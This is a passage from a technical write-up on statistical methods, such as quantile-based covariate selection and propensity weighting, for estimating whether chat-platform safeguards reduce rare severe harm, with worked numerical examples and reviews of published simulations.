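Omitting a confounder can leave the estimated mean effect unbiased even when the confounder changes expected outcomes. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which the hidden variable U follows a bell curve centred on zero, the amount of treatment is U², and the outcome is U plus the effect of the treatment. U completely explains both the treatment and the rest of the outcome, yet omitting it doesn't bias their estimate, because U and U² are uncorrelated. But people whose U is far from zero in either direction get the most treatment, so heavily treated people would have more very high and very low outcomes even if the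 treatment had no effect.

### When cancellation is plausible

Economists distinguish between mean independence and full independence when they assume a comparison is fair. Mean independence means that the two groups would have had the same average outcome if treated alike, while full independence means that their whole distribution of outcomes would have been the same. Either can be assumed for whole groups or for people with the same covariates. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction between confounding in measure and confounding in distribution. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) note in *Causal Diagrams* that if there is no confounding in distribution, there is none in any measure of the effect, but the reverse does not hold. Confounding can even be absent from the difference between two risks but present in their ratio, according to *Exchangeability of Measures of Association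 Before and After Exposure Status Is Flipped*.

*Choosing Exogeneity Assumptions in Potential Outcome Models* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) describes a disagreement over whether to assume mean independence or full independence. Heckman, Ichimura and Todd preferred mean independence in 1998 because full independence is a far stronger assumption. Imbens replied in 2004 that a convincing case for mean independence usually supports full independence equally well. He reasoned that mean independence depends on the scale of the outcome, so it may hold for earnings but fail for the logarithm of earnings.

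Imbens's objection applies especially to harm scores, because their scales are often arbitrary. If the judge in the example scored severe cases 200 instead of 100, mean harm would be 5.4 with the safeguard and 3.6 without it. The confounding would then be visible in the mean, although nothing about the users had changed.

Masten and Poirier suggest judging either assumption by asking who gets the treatment at each level of the potential outcome. They prove that mean independence must fail if the probability of treatment only rises or only falls with the potential outcome. Mean independence can therefore hold without full independence only if that probability rises over some range and falls over another. In the example it falls and then rises, because the safeguard reaches 80% of users who would score 0, 20% of those who would score 3 and 80% of those who would score 100.

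Their results also give a condition for fairly comparing severe-harm rates when the safeguard has no effect. The share of users with the safeguard must be the same among those who would suffer severe harm as on the whole platform. In the example, these shares are 80% and 50%, so the severe-harm rate among users with the safeguard is 80/50 times the true rate of 1.5%, or 2.4%.

Exact cancellation is probably uncommon on real platforms. Operators tend to apply safeguards more often as the apparent risk rises. If adjustment doesn't remove that pattern, the mean will be biased as well as the tail. Suzuki and colleagues also expect perfect cancellation of positive and negative individual effects to be relatively rare in large samples. Cancellation would require something like a group of users who usually suffer less harm than others but occasionally suffer far more. Even so, partial cancellation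 can make the bias in the mean small enough to overlook.

Evidence that the safeguard reached ordinary users more or less at random does not rule out confounding among the severe cases. Masten and Poirier show a similar problem in data on young men in Uganda, some of whom rebels had abducted and forced to fight. For older men from larger households, the estimated effect of avoiding abduction on the median logarithm of wages was 0.54. When they assumed only that abduction was random among men in the middle half of the distribution of potential wages, the possible effects ranged from −3.42 to 3.42. Without an assumption about selection among the highest and lowest earners, the data could not determine even the effect on the median. The severe cases on a chat platform are an even smaller group at one extreme.

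### Rare traits and diluted bias

A confounder can also be hard to see in the mean because it is rare. This is probably the more common problem, since it doesn't require any cancellation.

Suppose 1,000 users have a trait that gives them a 10% chance of severe harm, and 100,000 users without the trait have a 0.1% chance. Each group has 100 severe cases, so the users with the trait, about 1% of the total, account for half of the severe harm. Severe cases get a harm score of 100. Among all other users, with or without the trait, 20% score 50 and the rest score 0. The trait raises the risk of severe harm a hundredfold but explains only about 0.2% of the variation in harm scores.

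The operator runs a safeguard for 90% of users with the trait and 50% of the others. Among users without severe harm, the safeguard lowers the share scoring 50 from 20% to 16%. It has no effect on severe harm.

| | With the safeguard | Without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the trait | 900 | 100 |
| Other users | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Severe cases, users with the trait | 90 | 10 |
| Severe cases, other users | 50 | 50 |
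| Severe rate | 0.28% | 0.12% |

An analyst who leaves out the trait estimates that the safeguard lowers mean harm by 1.85 points. The true reduction is 2.00, so the error is 7%, or about one standard error. The safeguard has no effect on the rate of severe harm, but the same omission makes it appear to more than double that rate. The error in the estimated difference between the rates with and without the safeguard is more than five standard errors. If users with the trait tended to avoid the safeguard instead, and only 10% of them had it, the rate of severe harm would appear to fall by more than half.

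Some analysts keep a covariate only if adjusting for it changes the estimate by more than 10%, one of the purely statistical rules that VanderWeele considers inadequate. Analysts who applied this rule to mean harm would drop the trait, but they would keep it if they applied the rule to the severe rate.

The trait might pass a significance test on mean harm in a log this large, but the test would be unreliable in a smaller one. For example, a sample from before the safeguard might have 50 users with the trait and 5,000 without it. The mean score would be about 9 points higher for users with the trait, with a standard error of nearly 5, so the test would miss the difference about half the time. The link to severe harm would be much easier to see, with about five severe cases among the 50 users and about five among the 5,000.

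*Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* warns that leaving out even weak predictors of the outcome can cause a bias that outweighs the gain in precision. This risk is greater for severe harm, because a variable that only weakly predicts mean harm can strongly predict harm in the tail.

### What full adjustment achieves

In principle, the same weights work for both the mean and the tail. If the propensity model is correct and includes every confounder, including those that affect only the tail, no covariance remains at any threshold, so the weights give the right mean, exceedance probabilities and quantiles. Sun and colleagues prove the result for quantiles by assuming full independence among cases with the same covariates. The problem arises when an analyst removes a covariate because it appears unrelated to the outcome, but has checked only the mean.

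Several automated methods select covariates that predict a high quantile of the outcome rather than its mean. A covariate can be a confounder at one quantile but not at another. In a simulation in *Quantile regression outcome-adaptive lasso*, three covariates that affect the treatment have no effect on the 0.25 quantile of the outcome but a strong effect on the 0.75 quantile. The paper therefore classes them as related only to the treatment at 0.25 and as confounders at 0.75.

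These classifications refer to quantiles among people with the same covariates, but the bias formula depends on a threshold for the whole platform, and the difference can matter. Suppose 20% of users are high-risk, and half of each risk group has a trait that more than doubles the chance of severe harm. Suppose also that severe cases score 80 and all others score 10.

| | Severe rate with the trait | Severe rate without it | 0.99 quantile with or without the trait |
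|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk users | 5% | 2% | 80 |
| Low-risk users | 0.5% | 0.2% | 10 |

The trait doesn't change the 0.99 quantile in either risk group, so a quantile regression at 0.99 would give it a coefficient of zero. Suppose a safeguard with no effect reaches 80% of users with the trait and 20% of the others. The severe rate is 1.23% among users with the safeguard and 0.73% among users without it, and the 0.99 quantiles are 80 and 10. An analysis that leaves out the trait therefore estimates a QTE of +70 when the true value is zero. To find confounders like this one, an analyst has to check which covariates change the chance of exceeding the platform-wide threshold.

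## What quantile-based covariate selection has shown

An analyst with hundreds of covariates may let an algorithm choose among them. A common choice, the outcome-adaptive lasso (OAL), keeps covariates that predict the mean outcome, so it can drop a confounder that affects only severe harm. Two newer methods select covariates using a quantile of the outcome instead of the mean. They have often given more accurate estimates than OAL in simulations, but none of those simulations includes a confounder that affects the tail but not the mean.

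### How the outcome-adaptive lasso works

A lasso is a regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients, which shrinks them all and sets the weakest to exactly zero. An ordinary lasso would be a poor way to build a propensity model, because it keeps whatever best predicts who gets the safeguard, including treatment-only covariates that make the weights more extreme. Shortreed and Ertefaie (2016), in *Data-Adaptive Variable Selection for Causal Inference*, avoid this by basing the penalties on the outcome. For a safeguard, their algorithm would work as follows:

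1. Regress the harm score on the safeguard and all the covariates by ordinary least squares. Call the coefficient of covariate j in this regression b_j.
2. Give each covariate a penalty weight of 1/|b_j|^γ, where γ is greater than 1.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts who got the safeguard. Its coefficients, a_j, minimise the usual measure of poor fit plus λ × (sum of |a_j|/|b_j|^γ).
4. Repeat step 3 for several values of λ, which sets the overall strength of the penalty. Keep the value with the smallest weighted imbalance, which is the sum over all covariates of |b_j| × |weighted mean of covariate j with the safeguard − weighted mean without it|.

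The penalty weights separate the covariates sharply. In every setting that *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting* (Choi and Brookhart, 2025) describes, γ is at least 5. At γ = 5, a covariate whose outcome coefficient is a tenth as large as another's gets a penalty 100,000 times as heavy.

This is useful for removing treatment-only covariates, but it also removes the trait U from the earlier example of a safeguard that does nothing. All the severe harm happened to users with U, but mean harm was 3 with or without it. In that log of 10,000 users, U's coefficient in the first step would be zero, give or take about 0.3, so U would be penalized far more heavily than a covariate that shifted mean harm by 3 points. The balance check in step 4 does not catch this, because it multiplies each covariate's imbalance by that covariate's coefficient from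 the first step. U could remain badly unbalanced and add almost nothing to the total.

OAL works well for its intended purpose. Under certain conditions, as the sample grows, it keeps all the confounders and outcome-only covariates and drops the rest. Shortreed and Ertefaie used it to study whether higher doses led to more symptoms of depression in patients taking opioids for chronic pain. After four months, patients on higher doses scored 0.86 points worse on a depression scale, but weighting reduced the gap to 0.13. When they repeated the selection from 37 covariates on 10,000 bootstrap samples, OAL always kept the patients' initial depression score but kept each of two pain measures only 34% of the time, so a single run can make the choice look more certain than it is.

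Shortreed and Ertefaie list rare binary outcomes as future work. Severe harm is this kind of outcome when it is measured as yes or no.

### Choosing covariates at a chosen quantile

*Quantile regression outcome-adaptive lasso* (QROAL) and the quantile outcome adaptive lasso (QOAL) of Shoji and colleagues modify OAL mainly by replacing the mean regression in its first step with a quantile regression, which estimates how each covariate shifts a chosen quantile among people who are alike in the other covariates. The penalties then depend on the quantile, so each method can select different covariates for the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles.

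The QROAL paper's first author, Yahang Liu, withdrew the preprint in August 2023, four days after submitting it, with the comment "Need polishing". The results are still informative because the paper reports its simulations in enough detail to show where the improvement comes from.

The simulations have 50 covariates, of which six matter. Three of the six affect the treatment and the 0.75 quantile of the outcome but not the 0.25 quantile. The true effect is 2 at both quantiles. The table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical distance between the estimated and true effects. The "ideal" model contains exactly the confounders and outcome-only covariates for the quantile being estimated, which an analyst with real data would not know.

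| Quantile | Sample size | QROAL | OAL | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 500 | 0.460 | 0.514 | 0.423 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.335 | 0.408 | 0.295 |
| 0.25 | 1,500 | 0.223 | 0.280 | 0.196 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.784 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.466 | 0.502 | 0.481 |
| 0.75 | 1,500 | 0.429 | 0.426 | 0.423 |

At the 0.25 quantile with 1,500 cases, OAL would need nearly 60% more data to match QROAL. Both methods nearly always found the important confounders with 1,000 or more cases. But OAL also kept the three covariates that predict treatment without affecting the outcome's 0.25 quantile, because they do affect its mean. QROAL kept them no more than about 20% of the time. OAL's error of 0.280 was almost the same as the 0.281 of a model that deliberately included every predictor of treatment. OAL's average estimate was 1.980, so nearly all of its error was random variation, not bias.

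At the 0.75 quantile, the same three covariates are confounders. They also predict the mean, so OAL finds them too, and the two methods perform about equally well in the largest sample. The only sign of a difference in bias is at a sample size of 500, where both methods missed some confounders. OAL's average estimate was 6.5% too high and QROAL's was 3.4% too high. With another penalty setting, the biases were 9.7% for OAL and 3.5% for QROAL, but OAL had the smaller overall error, 0.701 against 0.779.

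The simulations therefore show that selecting covariates by quantile can avoid unnecessary adjustment. Testing whether it can also find a confounder that OAL misses would require a covariate that affects the treatment and a high quantile of the outcome but not the mean.

#### Smoking and depression in China

The QROAL paper also analyses 5,081 people from a survey of Chinese residents over 45, to estimate the effect of smoking on a depression score from 0 to 30. The methods agreed on 18 covariates, including sex, sleep, stroke and lung disease, and disagreed on these:

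| Covariate | QROAL, 0.25 | QROAL, 0.5 | QROAL, 0.75 | OAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Kept | – | – | Kept |
| Uric acid | Kept | – | – | – |
| White blood cells | – | Kept | – | – |
| Glycated haemoglobin | – | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Haemoglobin | – | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Marital status | – | – | Kept | Kept |
| Haematocrit | – | – | Kept | – |

The paper interprets the education result as a sign that schooling may matter more for people with mild symptoms than for those with more severe ones. That is possible, but the selected covariates can change from sample to sample, as in the opioid study, and the paper does not report how often each covariate would be kept in repeated samples.

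At the 0.75 quantile, the most relevant one to severe outcomes, choosing covariates with QROAL or OAL made little difference. Smoking raised the depression score by an estimated 0.924 points with QROAL's covariates and 0.930 with OAL's, and the confidence intervals were equally wide. The estimates differed more at the 0.25 quantile, where they were 0.831 with QROAL and 0.977 with OAL. QROAL's interval was also narrower there, by 24% or 9% depending on which of the paper's two upper limits for OAL (1.452 or 1.252) is correct. The true effect of smoking in these data is unknown, so the comparison cannot show which method was more accurate.

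### A covariate that affects only the spread

QOAL's simulations are more relevant to severe harm because one of their 20 covariates, the tenth, changes the spread of the outcome but not its mean. Across 10,000 simulated datasets per setting, Shoji and colleagues found that QOAL selected this covariate more often than OAL did at the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles. This is direct evidence that quantile regression can detect a covariate that mean regression misses.

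However, the covariate is not a confounder, because Shoji and colleagues gave it a coefficient of zero when they generated the treatment. Leaving it out therefore causes no bias, and including it could at most improve QOAL's precision.

Even that gain is hard to find. The table gives the error relative to the true effect in the simulation with unequal spread and 1,000 cases. The models in the last two columns use fixed covariates and apparently differ only in whether they include the tenth covariate.

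| Quantile | QOAL | OAL | Fixed model without the tenth covariate | Fixed model with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Including the tenth covariate in the fixed model does not change the results at two decimal places. QOAL's largest advantage over OAL is at the median, which the tenth covariate does not shift. So QOAL's smaller errors probably come mainly from how it handles the other covariates.

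QOAL can be less accurate than OAL when selecting covariates for their effect on the mean is sufficient. In a simulation with 1,000 cases where no covariate changed the outcome's spread, QOAL's error at the 0.25 quantile was about 10% larger.

In another simulation, one confounder raised the outcome by 0.6 for treated people and lowered it by 0.6 for untreated people. Both QOAL and OAL often dropped this confounder, because a regression that gives it a single coefficient averages the two effects to roughly zero. Something similar could happen with a safeguard that helps some users and provokes others. Fitting separate outcome regressions for users with and without the safeguard would reveal both effects.

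Shoji and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, QOAL drops covariates unrelated to the outcome. They state that the theorem does not guarantee that QOAL keeps covariates related to the outcome's quantiles. For an analyst worried about hidden confounding of severe harm, a guarantee of keeping those covariates matters more than a guarantee of dropping the unrelated ones.

#### Smoking and birth weight

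Shoji and colleagues applied both methods to 2,500 births in King County, Washington, to estimate how smoking during pregnancy affects birth weight.

| Quantile of birth weight | Raw difference | OAL | QOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −228 g | −111 g | −120 g |
| 0.5 | −195 g | −173 g | −171 g |
| 0.75 | −213 g | −158 g | −163 g |

Adjustment changes the estimates substantially, but the choice between OAL and QOAL changes them by less than 10 grams. The paper's text gives different QOAL estimates of −137, −162 and −157 grams. At every quantile, the two QOAL estimates differ from each other by more than QOAL differs from OAL, so the application gives no reason to prefer either method.

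The list of candidate covariates also includes the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain. Smoking may affect both, so adjusting for them could remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Choi and Brookhart call variables that the treatment affects "bad controls" and assume that the analyst has used knowledge of the subject to remove them before running any algorithm. Neither mean nor quantile regression can identify them, because they often predict the outcome very well.

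### From the 0.75 quantile to the 0.999 quantile

Neither paper goes beyond the 0.75 quantile, which is far from the tail of a harm score. In the Claude.ai study, severe potential for distorted beliefs began only above the 0.999 quantile. Shoji and colleagues warn that QOAL may be unstable at extreme quantiles and suggest basing the penalties on a quantile regression designed for extremes.

If the outcome follows a bell curve, the standard error formula for quantiles implies that quantile regression coefficients are about 2.7 times as noisy at the 0.99 quantile as at 0.75, and 6.9 times as noisy at 0.999. Matching the precision at 0.75 would take roughly 7 times as much data at 0.99 and 47 times as much at 0.999. Harm scores usually have longer tails than a bell curve, which makes extreme quantiles even harder to estimate.

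Noisy coefficients cause two kinds of selection error. The algorithm can keep an irrelevant covariate that has a large coefficient by chance and therefore gets a light penalty. It can also drop an important confounder whose coefficient is near zero by chance, because the penalty is then heavy. On a severity scale with only a few levels, even a strong confounder can have a coefficient of exactly zero.

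### Conditional quantiles and the overall quantile

Both methods select covariates using conditional quantiles, meaning quantiles among people with the same covariates, but the QTE compares quantiles of the whole population. A covariate can therefore have a coefficient of zero at the chosen quantile and still be a confounder for the QTE, as in the earlier example of high-risk and low-risk users. This problem is conceptual, so more data would not solve it. *From Conditional Quantile Regression to Marginal Quantile Estimation* proposes a link between the two kinds of quantile.

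A simplified version of QROAL's own simulation shows that this can also happen when scores are finely graded. Suppose half of all users have a trait, V is another covariate, and ε is random variation. V and ε both follow a standard bell curve and are unrelated to the trait or to each other. The outcomes are:

- V + ε for users without the trait
- V + 2ε + 0.674 for users with it.

The 0.25 quantile of ε is −0.674, so among users with the same V, the 0.25 quantile is V − 0.674 with or without the trait. The trait's coefficient is therefore zero at the 0.25 quantile, but the trait raises the 0.75 quantile by 1.35. The three covariates that QROAL is supposed to drop at 0.25 and keep at 0.75 follow the same pattern.

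In the whole population, however, the 0.25 quantile is −0.95 for users without the trait and −0.83 for users with it. Suppose a treatment with no effect reaches 80% of users with the trait and 20% of the others. An analyst who leaves out the trait estimates a QTE of +0.07 at the 0.25 quantile, when the true value is zero.

This bias is small because two effects nearly cancel. The trait spreads outcomes out around the conditional 0.25 quantile. For users with low V, the overall threshold of −0.95 is above that quantile, so the trait moves some users from below the threshold to above it. For users with high V, the threshold is below that quantile, so the trait moves some users from above the threshold to below it. The share below the threshold is 25% without the trait and 23.3% with it. At the 0.75 quantile, the effects do not cancel, and leaving out the trait gives a much larger false effect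 of +0.76.

Something like this probably explains why QROAL performed well at the 0.25 quantile. The ideal model in its simulations leaves out all three covariates, and its average estimate with 1,500 cases was 2.005, compared with a true value of 2. This result depends on the shape of the simulated data, and the classification of the covariates does not guarantee it.

The cancellation is weaker in the tail. Changing the constant from +0.674 to −2.326 makes the trait's coefficient zero at the 0.99 quantile instead. The table compares the two cases.

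| | Zero coefficient at 0.25 | Zero coefficient at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quantile without the trait | −0.95 | 3.29 |
| Overall quantile with the trait | −0.83 | 2.88 |
| Share beyond the first of these values, without the trait | 25% below | 1.0% above |
| Share beyond it, with the trait | 23.3% below | 0.6% above |
| Apparent change in this share from a useless treatment | −4% | −26% |

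If the outcome were a harm score, an analyst using the 0.99 quantile regression would drop the trait, which confounds severe harm, and wrongly conclude that a useless safeguard had cut severe harm by about a quarter. OAL would keep the trait, because it lowers mean harm by 2.3 points, an effect that a mean regression would easily detect.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers improve on parts of these methods, but the gap remains. Wu and Chen calculate QTEs from a weighted distribution function but still choose covariates with a lasso regression for the mean. They prove that the lasso selects the right covariates and pairs of interacting covariates in large samples, but they assume that the random errors in the outcome have the same spread for everyone. The proof therefore does not cover traits that change only the spread.

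Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effect Estimation for Longitudinal Data with High-Dimensional Confounding*, study how chemotherapy affects tumour DNA in the blood of lung cancer patients. They use one lasso to model the treatment and another to model a quantile of the outcome, then combine them so that small errors in either, including imperfect selection, have little influence on the estimated effect. But they assume that each confounder has the same effect at every quantile, which excludes confounders that matter only in the tail. They also estimate effects conditional on patients' characteristics rather than the overall QTE.

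The lasso models of Liu and colleagues come closer to what a study of severe harm needs. Their theory covers a whole range of outcome thresholds at once, and their joint confidence bands are useful for plotting many quantiles. They fit the propensity models with an ordinary logistic lasso, without OAL's outcome-based penalties, so a strong predictor of treatment would stay in the propensity model even if it had no effect on the mean. The drawback is that covariates that predict only treatment can stay in as well.

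*A doubly robust estimator for continuous treatments in high dimensions* bases OAL's penalties on distance correlation, which can detect any kind of association between a covariate and the outcome, whether the outcome's mean, spread or shape changes. The method is for treatments that vary in amount, such as a dose, but one could calculate the same penalties for a safeguard that is on or off. They would probably help with a trait like U, which changes the whole distribution. They may help less with a trait that affects only one conversation in a thousand, since the other 999 would dominate the correlation.

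Choi and Brookhart compared OAL with stable balancing weights, which need neither a propensity model nor an outcome regression to choose covariates. The method finds the least variable weights that bring each group's covariate averages close to those of the whole sample. In simulations of average effects, it generally had smaller errors than OAL, especially when treatment-only covariates were strong and many covariates were highly correlated. It is also useful for studying severe harm because it keeps a trait on the analyst's list balanced even if the trait has no effect on mean harm. However, the analyst still has to include the trait, and a long list can make balance hard to achieve. When Choi and Brookhart added squares and interactions to seven covariates in a study of heart patients, the overlap between the groups worsened.

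*Outcome-Adaptive Lasso with a Mixed-Effects Model under Partial Interference* (2026) extends OAL to grouped data where one person's treatment can affect others in the group. Correlated covariates also caused problems in this setting, and estimates of the treatment's direct effect became substantially biased as the correlations grew. The same could happen with chat logs, where covariates such as account age, earlier warnings and number of messages tend to be correlated.

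The same paper notes that OAL can lead to poor covariate choices when the outcome model is wrong, and describes a more cautious approach by Cho and Yang. They select covariates separately for the propensity model and the outcome model, then use every covariate that appears in either set. An analyst could extend this to severe harm by also keeping covariates that predict whether a score exceeds the severity threshold. The mean regression alone would have kept the trait in the example with a zero coefficient at 0.99, and the threshold regression would keep U, which has no effect on the mean.

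## Choosing covariates from the log

An algorithm cannot select a confounder that is missing from its input, so the analyst has to list candidate confounders from knowledge of the platform before checking which of them predict harm.

### Listing the candidates

A variable belongs on the list if it could plausibly affect both who gets the safeguard and the chance of severe harm. These are likely candidates on a chat platform:

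| Candidate | Why it might affect severe harm | Likely effect on mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the opening prompt | Personal topics carry more risk than technical ones | Clear |
| Moderation score of the opening prompt | Risky requests lead to harmful answers more often | Clear |
| Product (website, app, role-play feature) | Some products invite long, emotional conversations | Clear |
| Calendar time | Models, users and events change | Clear |
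| Language | Models and classifiers may be less reliable in some languages | Uncertain |
| Account age | People who have lost an account may open a new one | Faint, because most new accounts are ordinary |
| Earlier flags on the account | Past misuse may predict future misuse | Faint, because few accounts have any |
| Earlier retries after a refusal | Persistent users are more likely to get what they asked for | Faint |
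| Signs of vulnerability in earlier messages | People in distress may be easier to harm | Faint |

Sharma and colleagues provide evidence for part of this list. On Claude.ai, the potential for harm generally rose with the user's vulnerability, reliance on the assistant, emotional attachment to it and tendency to treat it as an authority. Severe vulnerability appeared in only about one in 300 conversations, so it could account for much of the severe harm while barely changing the mean. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential for harm seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, but such a trend makes the date a confounder whenever the safeguards also changed over that period.

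The last column of the table is a judgement, which an operator can check against its own log. An algorithm that selects covariates based on mean harm is most likely to drop the ones with weak effects. Kireyev's study of refusals adjusted only for the content and moderation score of the first message. That was reasonable for measuring whether users write again, but a study of severe harm would probably need the account's history too.

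### Leaving out what the safeguard changes

Every covariate has to describe the situation before the safeguard acted. Conversation length doesn't meet this requirement because a safeguard can shorten conversations, even though long conversations are more dangerous.

Suppose an operator assigns a safeguard at random to half of 20,000 conversations, so that a direct comparison is fair.

| | Without the safeguard | Severe | With the safeguard | Severe |
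|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 8,000 | 8 (0.1%) | 9,000 | 9 (0.1%) |
| Long conversations | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 48 (0.48%) | 10,000 | 34 (0.34%) |

The safeguard reduces severe harm by 29%. An analyst who adjusts for conversation length would weight each group so that 85% of its conversations are short, as in the whole log. The rate of severe harm would then be 0.39% without the safeguard and 0.46% with it, so the safeguard would appear to increase severe harm by about a fifth.

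The adjustment fails because the safeguard changes which users have long conversations. Without the safeguard, half of the long conversations come from determined users, whose risk is 2.5%, and half from less determined users, whose risk is 1.5%. The safeguard prevents harm by making the less determined users stop early, so only determined users remain in the long conversations.

Any covariate measured from messages sent after the safeguard acted can cause the same problem. In Kireyev's GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, users tried jailbreak tactics (tricks to get around the model's restrictions) in 17.3% of their non-empty messages after a refusal and 4.6% after an answer. A covariate recording whether the user ever attempted a jailbreak would therefore partly reflect the refusal. Sharma and colleagues rated vulnerability and attachment from whole transcripts, so an analyst using these ratings as covariates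 would have to redo them with only the text from before the safeguard acted.

Account history also needs a cut-off date. If the safeguard has been running for a month, a user's retries during that month may result from it. The analyst should count only flags and retries from before the safeguard's launch, and use the same cut-off for users who never had it.

### Selecting covariates that predict severe harm

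The analyst next has to decide which of the remaining candidates to put in the propensity model. The quantile-based methods from Shoji and colleagues and *Quantile regression outcome-adaptive lasso* can miss some confounders of severe harm, so it is safer to model the chance of crossing the severity threshold directly:

1. Choose the severity threshold, and let S be 1 for conversations above it and 0 for the rest.
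2. Fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty that predicts S from the candidates.
3. Fit a second lasso regression that predicts the harm score itself.
4. Combine the covariates from both regressions with those chosen in advance for subject reasons, such as earlier flags and signs of vulnerability.
5. Fit the propensity model with the combined list.

The model in step 2 is an established tool. *Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Quantile Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomizations* (2021) uses a penalised logistic regression to estimate the probability that an outcome falls below a given quantile. That paper studies randomised experiments and uses the regression to improve precision. Nobody appears to have tested the use proposed here, which is to find confounders of severe harm in a chat log.

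Step 3 is useful even to an analyst who cares only about severe harm. Far more conversations contribute information about the mean than about severe harm, so step 3 can detect a covariate whose link to severe harm is too weak for step 2 to find.

#### When there are few severe cases

Suppose a log contains 30 severe cases, and a trait that 10% of users have triples the risk. On average, 7.5 of those cases would come from users with the trait, compared with three if it made no difference. An irrelevant trait this common would account for seven or more cases only 2.6% of the time, so an analyst might use seven as the cut-off for keeping a trait. But the count for a trait that triples the risk would still fall below seven about 35% of the time, and the analyst would then drop a real confounder. If a useless safeguard reached 80% of users with the trait and 40% of the others, leaving out the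 trait would make the safeguard appear to increase severe harm by 27%.

Keeping every candidate isn't a good solution either. *The Impact of Confounder Selection in Propensity Scores for Rare Events Data* (Xu, Hou and Chambers, 2017) describes a study of a medication in pregnancy with 35 major birth defects, only five of them among the women who had not taken it. Weighting on all the potential confounders gave an odds ratio of 6.45, far from the other estimates. In simulated studies with 30 to 35 cases and at least 30 candidates, weighting on every candidate gave the most variable estimates of the ten approaches compared. Keeping only candidates with a significant link to the outcome worked better, but often missed at least one of the two true confounders.

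One remedy is to pool thresholds by counting moderate cases along with severe ones. This gives the regression more cases, but it can hide traits that affect only severe harm. If the log also has 600 moderate cases and the trait has no effect on them, about 67.5 of the 630 cases would come from users with the trait, compared with 63 if the trait affected neither kind of harm, a difference smaller than one standard error. Pooling works for traits that raise both moderate and severe harm, but an analyst should still check the severe cases separately and keep the covariates chosen in advance.

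A log from before the safeguard's launch is another good source of cases. The analyst can use it to learn what predicts severe harm without the safeguard, and can settle the list of covariates before seeing any results. The analyst can't use it to find traits that matter only once the safeguard is on, for example because refusals provoke certain users.

#### Confidence intervals after selection

When an analyst selects covariates and estimates the effect from the same conversations, an ordinary confidence interval does not account for the chance that another sample would have led to different covariates. Selecting them from an earlier log avoids this problem. Without an earlier log, the analyst can select covariates on half of the users and estimate the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Each selection then uses only half of the severe cases.

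Doubly robust methods, combined with a split like the one Kallus and colleagues use, reduce the effect of mistakes in choosing covariates. Their bias depends roughly on the product of the errors in the propensity model and the outcome model, so two small errors add little bias. A confounder missing from both models can still bias the estimate.

*Which Regularized Propensity-Score and Doubly Robust Methods Are Best Calibrated* (Karim and Hu, 2026) is the closest test of these methods for rare outcomes. Its simulated datasets had 4,500 people, 167 real candidate covariates from a US health survey, and a yes-or-no outcome that affected 9.3% of people. The 95% intervals from the outcome-adaptive lasso (OAL) contained the true effect 94.7% of the time. Intervals from four methods that combined a lasso with a doubly robust estimator were slightly too narrow, containing the true effect 91.6% to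 92.5% of the time.

This result is encouraging because the mean of a yes-or-no outcome is the exceedance probability, so OAL was selecting covariates for the right target. But each dataset had about 2.5 cases per candidate covariate, whereas a log with 30 severe cases and 100 candidates has 0.3. The simulated outcome was more than 100 times as common as severe potential for distorted beliefs on Claude.ai, and the true effect was always zero. With a few dozen severe cases, it is safer to rely mainly on a short list chosen in advance and to report how much the estimate changes when the algorithm adds to it.

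### What a text embedding can miss

Embeddings are an easy way to adjust for a prompt's content. But a general embedding mostly reflects a text's topic, and two texts on the same topic can carry very different risks.

In Kireyev's data, for example, one user asked for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours, and another asked for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. The prompts' embeddings had a similarity of 0.90, where identical texts score 1, and their moderation scores differed by 0.006. Treating these prompts as equivalent may be harmless when the outcome is whether the user writes again, but it is harder to defend when the outcome is severe harm.

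Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, shows mathematically when adjusting for a text's embedding is enough to remove confounding. The paper assumes that each text is a mixture of topics and that its words are random draws from that mixture. If the embedding is the average of the text's word vectors, its expected value depends only on the mixture. Under some further conditions, adjusting for the embedding is then equivalent to adjusting for the topic shares, so it removes confounding only if those shares capture all of it.

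Suppose two people write 200 words about insomnia and medication, and one of them adds that they have said goodbye to their friends. The added sentence barely changes the topic shares, even though it indicates a much higher risk. Short prompts also have noisier embeddings. The random error in an average of word vectors shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so a 25-word prompt has about twice the error of a 100-word one. Modern embedding models do more than average fixed word vectors, and may capture some of what this theory leaves out.

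Experiments suggest that text embeddings remove only part of the confounding. *From Text to Treatment Effects* (2024) found that using embeddings improved the estimates, but not as much as using the true confounders in the text. A specialised embedding model did about as well as a general one.

Training the embedding to predict the outcome doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024), which represents job histories similarly, warns that a representation trained this way can predict wages better but still omit enough information to cause a large bias. An embedding trained to predict mean harm could likewise omit the few phrases that signal severe harm. Some confounders may not be in the text at all, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) notes about its own simulation.

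The analyst can also use a language model to answer specific questions about the text logged before the safeguard acted, such as whether the user mentions a plan, a date or a particular victim. The answers become named covariates that the analyst can check against human labels, keep in the propensity model and include in balance checks.

#### Embeddings that reveal the treatment

An embedding can also encode the treatment. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) studies the effects of wording, such as whether a positive review increases sales. An embedding of the full review includes the positive words, so it can predict almost perfectly which reviews had the treatment, leaving almost no overlap between the groups.

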